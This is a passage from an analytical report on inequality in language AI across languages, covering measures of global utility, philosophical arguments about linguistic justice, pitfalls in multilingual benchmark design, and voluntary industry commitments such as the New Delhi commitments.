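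The power also changes which languages get priority. Blasi and colleagues found that a power near 1 favoured work on Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already served fairly well, because small improvements would reach many people. Intermediate powers favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba, Kurdish and Oromo. Powers near 0 favoured languages of very small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. In the two-language example, perfecting A adds more than perfecting B at power 1 (0.09 compared with 0.07), but perfecting B adds more at any power below about 0.89.

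A low power gives more weight to small languages, which are not always the worst served. Icelandic would gain weight even though GPT-5.5 translates it very well, while a large, poorly served language would lose weight. Whatever the power, if two languages have equal numbers of speakers, a rise in utility from 0.9 to 1.0 for one counts as much as a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 for the other. Giving priority to the worst served would require changing the utility term, for example by taking its square root. The rise from 0.3 to 0.4 would then add 0.085, and the rise from 0.9 to 1.0 would add 0.051.

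The measure also ignores differences within each language. In data on spoken questions that Blasi and colleagues used, speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania got about 10 percent less utility than Swahili speakers in Kenya.

The paper's performance figures are out of date. They come from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT, and many describe systems built for a single task. Languages without test results also lowered the scores. The question-answering data covered 17 of about 6,500 languages, so even perfect answers in all 17 would have given a global utility of 0.003 at power 0. The formula is still useful, but an evaluator would need to apply it to current results and separate untested languages from those with bad results.

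### Technology for the richest

Blasi and colleagues also compared how well a language's number of users and those users' approximate economic output predict the number of research papers on the language. Economic output was a much better predictor. Papers that covered more languages did not attract more citations, so researchers had little academic reason to work on more of them.

Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, builds a moral argument on this pattern. About two thirds of the research at the leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produces language technology, deals only with English. Søgaard argues that if the technology makes people richer or gives them more free time, it is unfortunate that it mainly serves "the richest and happiest among us". A gap that falls on people who are already worse off is more troubling than an equal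 gap between two rich countries, so the argument is stronger for Hausa than for Danish.

Søgaard also expects such gaps to grow. In a simulation, a company launches a product with 55 users, five of them from a minority group. The product learns from its users' data, and people join in proportion to how well it works for their group. On four artificial datasets, the gap between the groups widened over time. The simulation shows that gaps can grow this way, but in real translation systems, low-resource languages have gained more than high-resource ones since 2024.

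That trend matters for a common defence of working on English first. The defence, which draws on Rawls, is that today's inequality is acceptable because the benefits will eventually reach the worst off. Søgaard calls this a loophole, because nobody can be sure that the benefits will arrive. So far, OpenAI's models have improved enormously in Tigrinya translation but only slightly in Kinyarwanda. Kinyarwanda speakers therefore have reason to ask how long the promise of later benefits can justify the inequality.

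Developers' focus on English would be easier to excuse if they had no other text to work with. Søgaard replies that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, needed only 40 gigabytes of text, and that at least 100 languages have that much. The second claim is doubtful. It is based on each of these languages having more than two million web pages, but two million pages would add up to 40 gigabytes only if they averaged 20 kilobytes of text, or more than 3,000 English words. Current models also train on far more text than GPT-2 did. The argument that developers choose to focus on English is stronger for post-training, where a few thousand examples can make a difference.

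### Taking part as equals

Mor (2025), in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, bases the case against such gaps on the work of the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. For Fraser, justice means parity of participation, which requires "social arrangements that permit all to participate as peers in social life". Mor, a legal scholar, applies the three parts of this idea to language models:

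- Distribution concerns resources. People can't take part as equals if AI helps others to study, find work or get health information but serves them badly. They may also suffer unjustified penalties, for example when an automated moderator mistakes sarcasm for abuse and removes their posts.
- Recognition concerns status. Translating everything through English may give people access, but only on the condition that they adapt to someone else's language and culture.
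- Representation concerns who decides. Speakers of neglected languages rarely have a say in how companies design AI or use their communities' text, or in how governments regulate it.

Fraser holds that everyone affected by an institution has standing to make claims about it, wherever they live. By that principle, a Hausa speaker in Kano can have a complaint of injustice against an American company or the rules that govern it.

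Parity of participation does not require equal scores. A two-point gap on a medical exam probably stops nobody from participating, while a chatbot that answers in the wrong language might. The principle explains well why large gaps in important services are unjust, but it doesn't tell an evaluator how large a gap must be to count as unjust. Mor's evidence for misrecognition is weaker than the evidence for unequal distribution, because it is partly the same evidence of poor performance. A company may neglect a language because its speakers have little money, without anyone thinking less of the language.

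Shorten and Morales-Gálvez describe a similar division among philosophers. Distributive egalitarians ask whether people have equal shares of something valuable, while relational egalitarians ask whether people can deal with one another as equals. In the relational view, the distribution of a good matters because it shapes how people relate to one another.

### Linguistic justice and the spread of English

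Philosophers were debating fairness between languages long before chatbots, mostly about schools, public services and English as a common language. In *Linguistic Injustice for the Sake of Greater Social Justice*, Van Parijs (2020) describes three ways the dominance of one language can be unjust, each of which has a counterpart in AI: free riding, unequal opportunities and a lack of equal esteem.

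Native English speakers free-ride when others spend years learning English, because they gain a common language without the effort. In *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride*, Van Parijs proposes that each group bear costs in proportion to its benefits. If English speakers got three quarters of the benefit, they would pay three quarters of the cost. Training data may allow similar free-riding. Filipinos and Nigerians who write online in English help to improve English-language models, and developers could return some of that benefit by investing in Tagalog or Hausa. But this argument is weakest for people who have never written in English, because they have contributed nothing for others to free-ride on, though they may be the worst served.

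The argument from opportunity covers them better. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez list public information, schooling and healthcare among the services that people receive unequally because of language. As chatbots take over parts of those services, their failures also make people's opportunities unequal. Esteem is at stake when a system responds as if a language were not worth answering in, for example when models answered Zulu medical questions in another language.

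### Speakers who also know English

Many people who speak a poorly served language can switch to English, and Van Parijs gives a principled reason to accept some pressure to do so. More and more decisions that affect social justice involve people with different native languages, who need an easy way to communicate. Van Parijs concludes that pursuing social justice as a whole requires accepting some linguistic injustice, and that material inequality usually matters more.

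In 2020, this argument relied on the assumption that machine translation could not replace English as a common language. Van Parijs listed Pixel Buds, Google's earphones with a translation feature, among the "tempting yet unrealistic alternatives" to English. The best models now translate Albanian and Maltese nearly as well as German, so speakers of those languages have less need for a common language. Speakers of Fijian or Quechua have gained little from this progress. The gap in translation quality between languages therefore now helps determine who still has to learn English.

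Learning English also takes a lot of time. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez cite a common estimate of 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work. They add that the spread of English increasingly excludes people who speak little or no English from important opportunities.

Suppose that 4 million of B's 10 million speakers are also fluent in A. They can switch to A and get a utility of 0.9, which raises the average for B's speakers from 0.3 to 0.54. The other 6 million still get 0.3. Bilingualism reduces the number of people affected by a gap, but the gap is just as large for those who can't switch, and they are often the people with the least schooling. An evaluator should therefore ask how many speakers can really switch, instead of treating a whole country as bilingual because English is an official language.

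Switching to English doesn't solve every problem even for fluent speakers, since a chatbot that lacks facts about Nigeria lacks them in English too. May, a scholar of language policy, raises a different objection, that political theorists often treat languages as mere tools for communication and ignore their part in people's identity. This objection supports serving people in the language they choose. Whether it requires every service to be equally good is less clear, since a person can value a language deeply and still prefer to read a contract in another one.

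### The cost of small languages

Building a dataset and paying people to check it costs roughly as much for a small language as for a large one. A $9 million project would cost 10 cents per speaker for a language with 90 million speakers, 90 cents for one with 10 million, and about $24 for Icelandic. With a limited budget, equal quality in 7,000 languages would mean spending heavily on tiny communities while much larger groups waited.

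The philosopher Alan Patten argues that governments should offer public services in minority languages as well as the majority language, with more support for languages that have more speakers and modest services for the smallest groups. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez call this the most influential theory of its kind. Applied to AI, it might mean full training and testing for a language with 50 million speakers. For one with 50,000, it might mean reliable emergency information and a clear warning about what the system can't do. The cost objection defeats a demand for equal scores in every language, but not a standard that varies with the number of speakers.

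Cost per speaker also can't excuse the neglect of large languages. If cost per speaker determined where research went, the number of speakers would predict research better than wealth does, but Blasi and colleagues found the opposite. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) attributes this to companies that build mainly for high-income markets, and calls for models with explicit guarantees of equal performance or fairness across languages. A guarantee for every language would face the high cost per speaker of small languages, but one limited to languages with, say, more than 10 million speakers would not.

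Søgaard considers the related argument that English should come first because it offers a large market and quick feedback. Søgaard replies that arguments from opportunity could justify putting English first indefinitely, because English will be the best opportunity next year as well, partly as a result of this year's investment. An argument from need stops applying once the need is met. Søgaard accepts special needs as a good reason for unequal effort, such as building extra tools for languages with very complex words.

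Some work also costs little. Blasi and colleagues point to UniMorph and Universal Dependencies, two projects in which experts around the world pooled small, carefully made grammar datasets, mostly in return for academic credit. Translation and speech systems need far more data and computing power than volunteers alone can supply. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) ranks languages by how ready their communities are for language technology, based on technical, economic and infrastructural conditions, and identifies places with unused capacity, where limited funding would achieve the most. But a funder who followed such an index alone would pass over the communities with the fewest resources.

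### Making the best worse

A company can close the gap between its English and Fijian services by making the English one worse, which would not help Fijian speakers. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. It applies to a recommendation that Mor quotes from the researcher Monojit Choudhury, that developers minimise the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest performance. In the two-language example, the weaker model eliminates the gap but leaves the average speaker worse off than any other plan would.

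Even the global utility measure can rise through levelling down. When the best possible performance is unknown, Blasi and colleagues divide each language's score by that of the best language. Suppose A scores 70 and B scores 35, which gives utilities of 1 and 0.5 and a global utility of 0.95 at power 1. If A's score fell to 50, its utility would still be 1, B's would rise to 0.7, and global utility would rise to 0.97, although nobody had gained. Dividing by a fixed maximum, as the researchers did for translation, avoids this.

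Søgaard suggests that conferences could reject all papers on English for a year, much as some cities have car-free Sundays. The aim is to redirect effort rather than to level down, and existing English systems would go on working. One leading conference accepted 702 papers in 2022, and Søgaard wants a similar number that study other languages or use less biased groups of annotators. Søgaard admits that some researchers might evade the ban by machine-translating English datasets. A year without English research would also delay useful things such as better spam filters. Whether the ban would help depends on how much effort it redirected.

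Relative position matters when people compete. If a chatbot writes excellent job applications in English and poor ones in Spanish, improving only the English ones can hurt a Spanish speaker who wants the same job. But better medical advice for one patient doesn't make another patient sicker. Most of the services in this debate are like medical advice, so premise 3 is strongest as a complaint that some people get inadequate service. The gap is evidence that better service is possible.

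### What states and companies owe

Human rights law gives some of these moral claims a legal form. Mor relies mainly on two treaties from 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to protect the rights it lists, including the right to take part in public affairs, regardless of a person's language. It also bars states from denying linguistic minorities the right to use their own language. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes a right to "enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications".

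Mor concludes that states should fund datasets and benchmarks, support tests in neglected languages and set standards. The treaties don't mention chatbots, and a right to use one's language does not obviously include a right to software that works in it. The legal argument is strongest when a government itself uses AI, for example to explain voting rules or decide on benefits, because unequal quality then affects rights the state must already protect equally. The argument is weaker across borders, because the civil and political covenant covers people within a state's territory and jurisdiction, and the United States, home to many leading AI companies, has never ratified the economic and social one.

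Those companies may reply that they are private businesses and owe nobody equal service. Søgaard treats this as an argument from procedure, in which an outcome is acceptable because the people entitled to decide made the decision. But society already limits what companies and researchers may do, for safety and to prevent discrimination. This shows that limits can be legitimate, though a duty to serve every language equally would still need its own justification.

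Mor turns to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should avoid harming human rights, check for harm, address what they find and give people a way to complain. The principles are not legally binding, but Meta, Microsoft and Apple have adopted them. A UN project that applies them to technology warns that poor performance for some linguistic groups "may in itself constitute a form of discrimination". The UN human rights office also wants the checks to continue throughout a system's life and cover its training data, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

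Mor argues that companies have lighter duties than states, and that dominant companies have heavier duties than small ones. This fits the principles, which let the means vary with a company's size and the severity of the harm. A start-up that builds a Danish tax assistant does not wrong Zulu speakers by leaving them out. A company is harder to excuse for leaving them out if its general chatbot has hundreds of millions of users and becomes the usual way to get information.

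A duty to avoid harm is also easier to establish than a duty to provide a benefit. A company that offers nothing in Fijian leaves Fijian speakers where they were. But if a company's chatbot accepts a medical question in Fijian and gives a confident wrong answer, the person may end up worse off than with no answer. The company is responsible for that harm even if it owes nobody equal service, and it can't know how often the harm occurs unless it tests in Fijian.

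## What makes a multilingual evaluation valid

According to premise 4, tests in English do not reveal performance gaps. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, both solved 99.6 percent of a set of school maths problems in English. In Swahili, Gemini solved 99.2 percent and gpt-oss-20b only 81.2 percent. A school in Tanzania that chose between them on their English scores would not have known about this difference.

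Those scores come from a corrected version of the test. In the original version, GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English, but *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) traced nearly all of that gap to faults in the test. So although English tests can hide real gaps, a faulty multilingual test can show gaps that don't exist. The step from premise 4 to the conclusion that developers should test in other languages depends on those tests being valid.

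A test is valid if its scores reflect what people take them to measure. It is reliable if it gives similar results each time. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) apply this distinction to gaps between languages. They consider a measure of disparity valid only if a smaller gap in scores means that the system is more equally useful to people. Validity also depends on the purpose. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) ask of any benchmark "valid for whom and for what?" For example, maths problems may be a valid test of arithmetic in Swahili without showing whether a chatbot can advise a Tanzanian farmer.

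### Errors in translation and scoring

Professional translators put the 250 English maths problems in the MGSM benchmark into ten languages, but some translations changed the answer. In one English problem, "every second glass" is cheaper, while in the German version every additional glass is cheaper. Another German version dropped the word "not", so the question became how many girls were in the Girl Scouts instead of how many were not.

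A common scoring program caused further errors. It read a full stop as a decimal point, but in French a full stop can separate thousands, so the program took 2.000 to mean two. Peter and colleagues fixed the questions and the program separately, which shows how much each contributed to GPT-5's gap:

| Questions | Scoring program | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 |
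| Original | Improved | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 |
| Corrected | Original | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 |
| Corrected | Improved | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 |

The program distorted scores even more in Bengali. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program could not read. Improving the program alone raised the model's score from 45.2 to 86.4 percent.

These corrections probably missed some errors. The researchers looked for faults mainly where most strong models had failed, so they would have overlooked a mistranslation that made a problem easier. The problems are also now so easy that they can't separate the best models, which may still have gaps on harder tasks.

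Machine translation adds other faults. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, checked five English benchmarks that Thellmann and others had machine-translated into 20 European languages in 2024. In one, where a model chooses the best continuation of a text, 327 of 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language. On an automated measure of translation quality from 0 to 1, the German, Danish and Swedish translations scored about 0.87 and the Latvian ones 0.75, so a model might do worse in Latvian partly because the questions are translated less well. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how a question and its answer options can stop fitting together grammatically when a program translates them separately.

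Bad translation can also hide a gap. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) tested models on translations of MMLU, a widely used English exam with 57 subjects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on Yoruba questions translated by machine than on the same questions translated by humans. The researchers suggest that the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text. If so, the machine-translated test would overstate how well the models answer people who write natural Yoruba. Evaluators cannot correct for translation faults with a fixed adjustment, because the faults can raise or lower scores, as *HealMed* also found when experts revised its questions.

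### Questions that assume American knowledge

A perfectly translated question can still test the wrong knowledge. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three annotators per question. By majority vote, the annotators judged that 28 percent of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those that required geographic knowledge, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe. In one subject, models must judge actions by moral standards in the United States. When translated into Yoruba, those questions test whether a model can apply American norms in that language, something few Yoruba speakers need it to do.

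The other 72 percent, including most of the science and medicine questions, are less affected. Singh and colleagues also report that the ranking of the 14 models they tested changed more on the culturally sensitive questions (5.7 rank changes per language on average) than on the neutral ones (3.4). That comparison is weaker than it looks because they compared both rankings with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, most of which are neutral, so the neutral questions were bound to give a more similar ranking.

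Adding questions about more countries does not necessarily make an evaluation more valid. Zahra and colleagues examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. It has 128 questions about Colombia, but 117 of them ask when a municipality was founded, and all 117 came from one contributor. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4 percent of the benchmark concerns the Global South. A count of countries or questions would make Colombia look well covered, but a model could answer nearly all of the Colombian questions correctly and still be unable to answer any about the country's schools or hospitals.

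### Weak judges and leaked questions

A language model that is weak in a language is also likely to be a poor judge of free-text answers in it. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) had native speakers and two models, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, rate health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The two models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the native speakers' ratings. The models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while the native speakers marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and poor language.

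Automated judges therefore need to be checked against people even when two of them agree. The low correlation is partly a result of the judges' high marks, which varied too little to track people's ratings closely. The judges' average ratings still put the three models they assessed in roughly the same order as people's did. This makes the judges more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is good enough for patients.

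A separate problem is that a model may have memorised the answers, since researchers often publish benchmarks online, where developers collect training data. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) looked for this by rewording each question nine times. A model that does better on the original wording than on the rewordings has probably seen the original. Across seven recent models, they found signs of a leak in 45.5 percent of model-language combinations for MGSM and 1.7 percent for *Global MMLU*. Their threshold would flag about 5 percent of combinations by chance, so the *Global MMLU* figure is not evidence of a leak.

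Leaks distort comparisons between languages when they are uneven. If a model has memorised the English questions but not the Telugu ones, the gap between its abilities in the two languages will look larger than it is. In a second test, models had to pick out the original wording from among decoys. For MGSM, they succeeded 44 percent of the time in English and 30 percent of the time in other languages (guessing would give 20 percent). This is consistent with an uneven leak, but GPT-4.1 generated the decoys, and Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that in some low-resource languages the decoys were too similar to the original to tell apart.

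Translation can also hide the fact that a model was trained on test questions. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) explains that training on a translated copy of a benchmark can raise a model's score on the English original while going undetected by tools that check only English. The simplest protection is to keep the questions private, as Burkert and colleagues do, but outsiders then cannot check them for translation errors.

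### Averages that hide the worst-served languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, asked models questions about local facts in 31 languages. The three best models, all from 2024, had almost the same average:

| Model | Average score | Best language minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | 34.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 39.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 48.8 points |

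The difference between the scores for the best and worst languages can also mislead. One version of Qwen2.5 had a difference of only 8 points because it averaged 2.5 percent, so even its best score was low. Only a separate score for each language avoids both problems.

Averages across several benchmarks have another flaw, since each benchmark covers different languages. In the results that Hu and colleagues analysed, Haitian Creole appeared in just one of 11 datasets, and it was an easy one. A simple average therefore placed Haitian Creole among the ten best-served languages. They propose estimating the score that a typical model would get:

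*expected score = overall average + effect of the language + effect of the task*

Removing the effect of the easy task moved Haitian Creole down to 34th. They then compare each model's actual score with the expected one:

*performance realisation ratio = actual score ÷ expected score*

They measure a model's unevenness as the standard deviation of these ratios divided by their mean. A model whose ratios are all equal scores zero.

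This measure shows whether a model is more uneven than its competitors, but not whether they all share a failure. A model that matched the average translation scores Burkert and colleagues found, 0.88 in German and 0.29 in Fijian, would have a ratio of 1 in both languages and no unevenness. Hu and colleagues chose this on purpose. They call a model fair if it lets every language reach what is achievable with current resources. A Fijian speaker could reply that the lack of resources is the injustice. The expected scores still show the gap between German and Fijian, so evaluators should publish them alongside the unevenness.

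### Translated and native benchmarks

A translated benchmark has the same questions in every language, so if the translations are good, a difference in scores reflects the language. But questions written for one country may leave out topics that matter in another. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English into Hindi might not include the questions Indian users have about tuberculosis symptoms and treatment.

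In a native benchmark, speakers write the questions directly in the language tested, so they can ask about what matters locally. However, scores are hard to compare across languages because one group of writers may produce easier questions than another. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages in *MultiLoKo*, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were less complex.

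A benchmark with one set of questions cannot be both fully comparable across languages and fully relevant to each place. Comparison requires asking the same questions everywhere, but a question that matters equally in Hanoi, Kano and Lima is unlikely to test what is particular to any of them.

*MultiLoKo* contains both native questions and questions translated from English, and a single model's scores on the two kinds in the same language differed by up to 22 points. Yet the models ranked in the same order on both. A translated benchmark may therefore be good enough for deciding which of two models is better overall, but not for measuring how well either works in Khmer. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), scores on local benchmarks also correlated more strongly with the judgments of local people (0.68) than scores on translated benchmarks did (0.47).

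Translating questions in both directions makes up for some of what translated and native test sets each lack. Bengali ranked 26th on its native questions in *MultiLoKo*, but rose to 4th when Hupkes and Bogoychev used English translations of those questions. The models' main problem was evidently reading or writing Bengali, not the difficulty of the questions. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) translates maths problems both from and into Korean, because a pattern that appears in only one direction may come from the translation. Romanou and colleagues also paired native exam questions with English versions, but some local questions made little sense in English. A practical compromise is to use a translated set for comparison and a native set for local needs, and to report the two scores separately.

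### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model would answer 80 percent of all possible questions of some kind correctly. A test contains only a sample of those questions, so the measured score will vary by chance. The 95 percent margin of error for a true score *p* and *n* questions is:

*margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]*

If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent, a test with 100 questions has a 95 percent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.078, or about 8 points. A measured score anywhere from 72 to 88 percent would be unsurprising.

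Detecting a gap takes more questions, because the scores in both languages vary. It also depends on the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 80 percent power and a different set of questions in each language, the number needed per language is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

For a fall from 80 to 75 percent, this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 questions. Smaller gaps quickly become expensive to detect:

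| Score in English | Score in the other language | Questions needed per language |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% | 78% | 6,500 |

Many benchmarks are too small to reliably detect small differences in accuracy between languages. The version of *Global MMLU* that people have fully translated or checked has 400 questions per language, so it can reliably detect a drop from 80 percent accuracy only if the drop is about 8 points or more.

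Translated benchmarks need fewer questions than native ones to measure a gap between languages, because each question appears in both languages. Only the questions that a model gets right in one language and wrong in the other affect the gap. If a model gets 10 percent of the questions right only in English and 5 percent right only in Hausa, the gap is 5 points, and about 470 questions are enough to detect it (7.84 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025).

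Testing many languages also produces false gaps. If a model's true score were 34 percent in all 31 languages, and each were tested with 250 questions, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 12 points by chance. The gaps of 35 to 49 points in *MultiLoKo*, which used 250 questions per language for these results, are far too large to be due to chance.

Adding questions to an evaluation reduces chance error but doesn't correct for faulty questions. GPT-5's apparent 17.6-point gap in French was almost entirely false, even though it was well outside the margin of error.

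### Which languages have tests

Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India mapped 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. Many other languages appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check a result in those languages against a second test. The paper gives the share of such languages as 36 percent but their number as 48 of 219, which is 22 percent.

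The depth of testing is even more unequal. The ten languages with the most resources have tests for a median of 14 out of 15 kinds of task. The 160 with the fewest typically have tests for one to three, often translation or sorting texts by topic or sentiment. A good result on those tasks is no evidence that a model can follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Safety tests are scarce in every language and almost absent in low-resource ones.

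Across all combinations of dataset and language, 56 percent of the tests are translations from English, 36 percent are native and 8 percent are partly adapted. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of native tests because researchers built benchmarks specifically for African languages. The Oceanic languages, which include Fijian, do not appear. However, the 51 benchmarks are only a selection, and the Fijian tests by Burkert and colleagues show that a language missing from the selection may have tests elsewhere.

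Where a language has no suitable benchmark, a model's translation quality can serve as a first check. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring translation quality across many languages and then choosing which ones to test in depth. In that study, translation quality was a weaker guide to performance on maths problems and regional exam questions, so a good translation score cannot replace those tests.

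### Building a test with local experts

The Collective Intelligence Project built Samiksha, a benchmark of health questions in Indian languages, with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people in India for data work. They began with the people who would use the system. The project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes this bottom-up approach as the reverse of the usual one.

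For a pilot in mid-2025, Hamna and colleagues interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. The organisations suggested topics and described what makes a good answer. Fifteen paid native speakers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They also adapted questions from the logs of a working chatbot, but those were often too short to make sense outside the original conversation.

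Many of the questions probably wouldn't appear in a translated exam. One person had heard that papaya leaves help against dengue and asked whether it was true. Another asked about giving birth vaginally after an earlier Caesarean, while relatives were pressing for a second child. The organisations also pointed out that people rarely give all the relevant details at first, so a good chatbot should ask for them before answering. An exam with one fixed answer per question cannot test whether a chatbot does this.

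Bhatia and colleagues say that India's community health workers, known as ASHA workers, helped create Samiksha. The workers' part in the pilot seems to have been indirect. One organisation reported that ASHA workers preferred short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones. The 15 writers were familiar with healthcare and had done other data work for Karya, but Hamna and colleagues do not describe them as health workers.

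A test made with local participation can still be unrepresentative or medically unsound. The writers were between 19 and 36 years old, and all but one had a university education, so older and less educated patients might ask different things. Example questions also influenced what they wrote. After seeing one about snake bites, several wrote about rat bites. Native speakers rated accuracy using general knowledge, which is enough to notice a confusing answer but not a wrong dose. The researchers plan to involve more experts in judging accuracy. According to Microsoft, Samiksha has since grown to 11 languages, more than 20,000 data points and 100,000 human evaluations.

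### What to demand of a claim that a model supports a language

A developer may say that a model "supports" Hausa when it only produces text in Hausa. Uppadhyay and colleagues argue that support requires evidence that the system works for users in their own linguistic and cultural setting. Of the 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 that they examined, 35 percent reported no multilingual tests, and only four reported any multilingual safety testing.

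A reader should ask for:

- the score in Hausa itself, for the exact model and settings on offer, next to the English score;
- the tasks tested, including safety if people will rely on the answers;
- the number of questions and the margin of error;
- who wrote or translated the questions, and who checked them;
- who marked the answers, and how often fluent speakers agreed with any automated judge;
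- what the developer did to keep the questions out of the training data.

Someone independent of the developer should also be able to repeat the test. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) describes a public scoreboard that retests current models daily, which makes it a convenient first check. But the scoreboard relies on existing benchmarks, so leaks and translation errors can affect it too.

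A claim that met these requirements might read: "This version gave acceptable answers to 78 percent of 1,100 unpublished health questions in Hausa, plus or minus 2.4 points, and to 90 percent of matched questions in English. Nurses in Kano wrote the questions and marked the answers." A clinic could use that result to decide whether to offer the chatbot to patients, but a legal aid office in the same city would need a different test.

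## What governments and companies have committed to

Governments, companies and foundations have made mostly voluntary promises based on this argument. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which has binding rules on training and test data, but those rules do not mention language.

| Instrument | Date | Who takes it on | What it says | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | UN member states | Recognises cultural and linguistic diversity | No |
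| EU AI Act, Article 10 | 2024 | Developers of high-risk systems | Data must suit the people and the setting a system is meant for | Yes |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | February 2026 | AI companies | Help build evaluations in underrepresented languages | No |
| Joint commitment on language | September 2026 | 60 initial signatories | 3.4 billion people able to use AI in their own language within five years | No |

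UN DESA's *Mind your language* describes how campaigners won explicit recognition of linguistic diversity in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, after early discussions had folded it into the broader subject of accessibility. At the summit that adopted the compact, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was working toward covering 1,000 of the world's most spoken languages, about one in seven of all languages. But a company can cover a language badly, as GPT-4o Mini's poor performance in Fongbe shows.

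### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi commitments are about testing and were announced by India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, on 19 February 2026. They came out of the India AI Impact Summit but are separate from the summit's declaration, which 89 countries and international organisations endorsed. The summit was the fourth in a series that began in 2023 with a focus on the existential risks of advanced AI and had shifted by 2026 to AI's real-world impact (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

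The companies made two promises. One is to publish anonymised data on how people use AI. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is to work with governments and local organisations to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluation in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The companies keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

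This second promise relies mainly on premise 4, that existing tests do not show how well systems work outside English. Its stated purpose is broader. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw says the aim is for AI to work "effectively across languages and across countries". The Indian government also presented the commitments as a matter of equity, which is closer to premise 3, while Fortune (2026) reported them under the heading of safety.

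Bhatia and colleagues describe the promise as a nonbinding requirement to conduct multilingual evaluations, but according to IANS, companies promised only to help develop the means of evaluation. Under that wording, a company could keep the promise by paying for a Telugu benchmark, even if it never published its own model's score.

The IANS account also does not define "underrepresented". Hindi has far less web text than its number of speakers would suggest, yet it is already among the languages with the most benchmarks. Another Hindi benchmark would count towards the promise but would not help the many languages that appear in only one dataset or none.

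Even so, Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the summit, treats the language promise as better than the one on usage data. It argues that the language promise deals with "a concrete and identifiable challenge", while the usage data promise takes the spread of AI for granted and only measures the effects afterwards.

### Who signed, and who checks

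The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, lists eleven companies behind the commitments. Seven are international (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket).

No Chinese developer is on that list, although Chinese companies make many of the open-weight models, and some of those, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, have very large gaps. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have some of the smallest gaps. The commitments could still improve these companies' cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which translated German very well and Fijian hardly at all.

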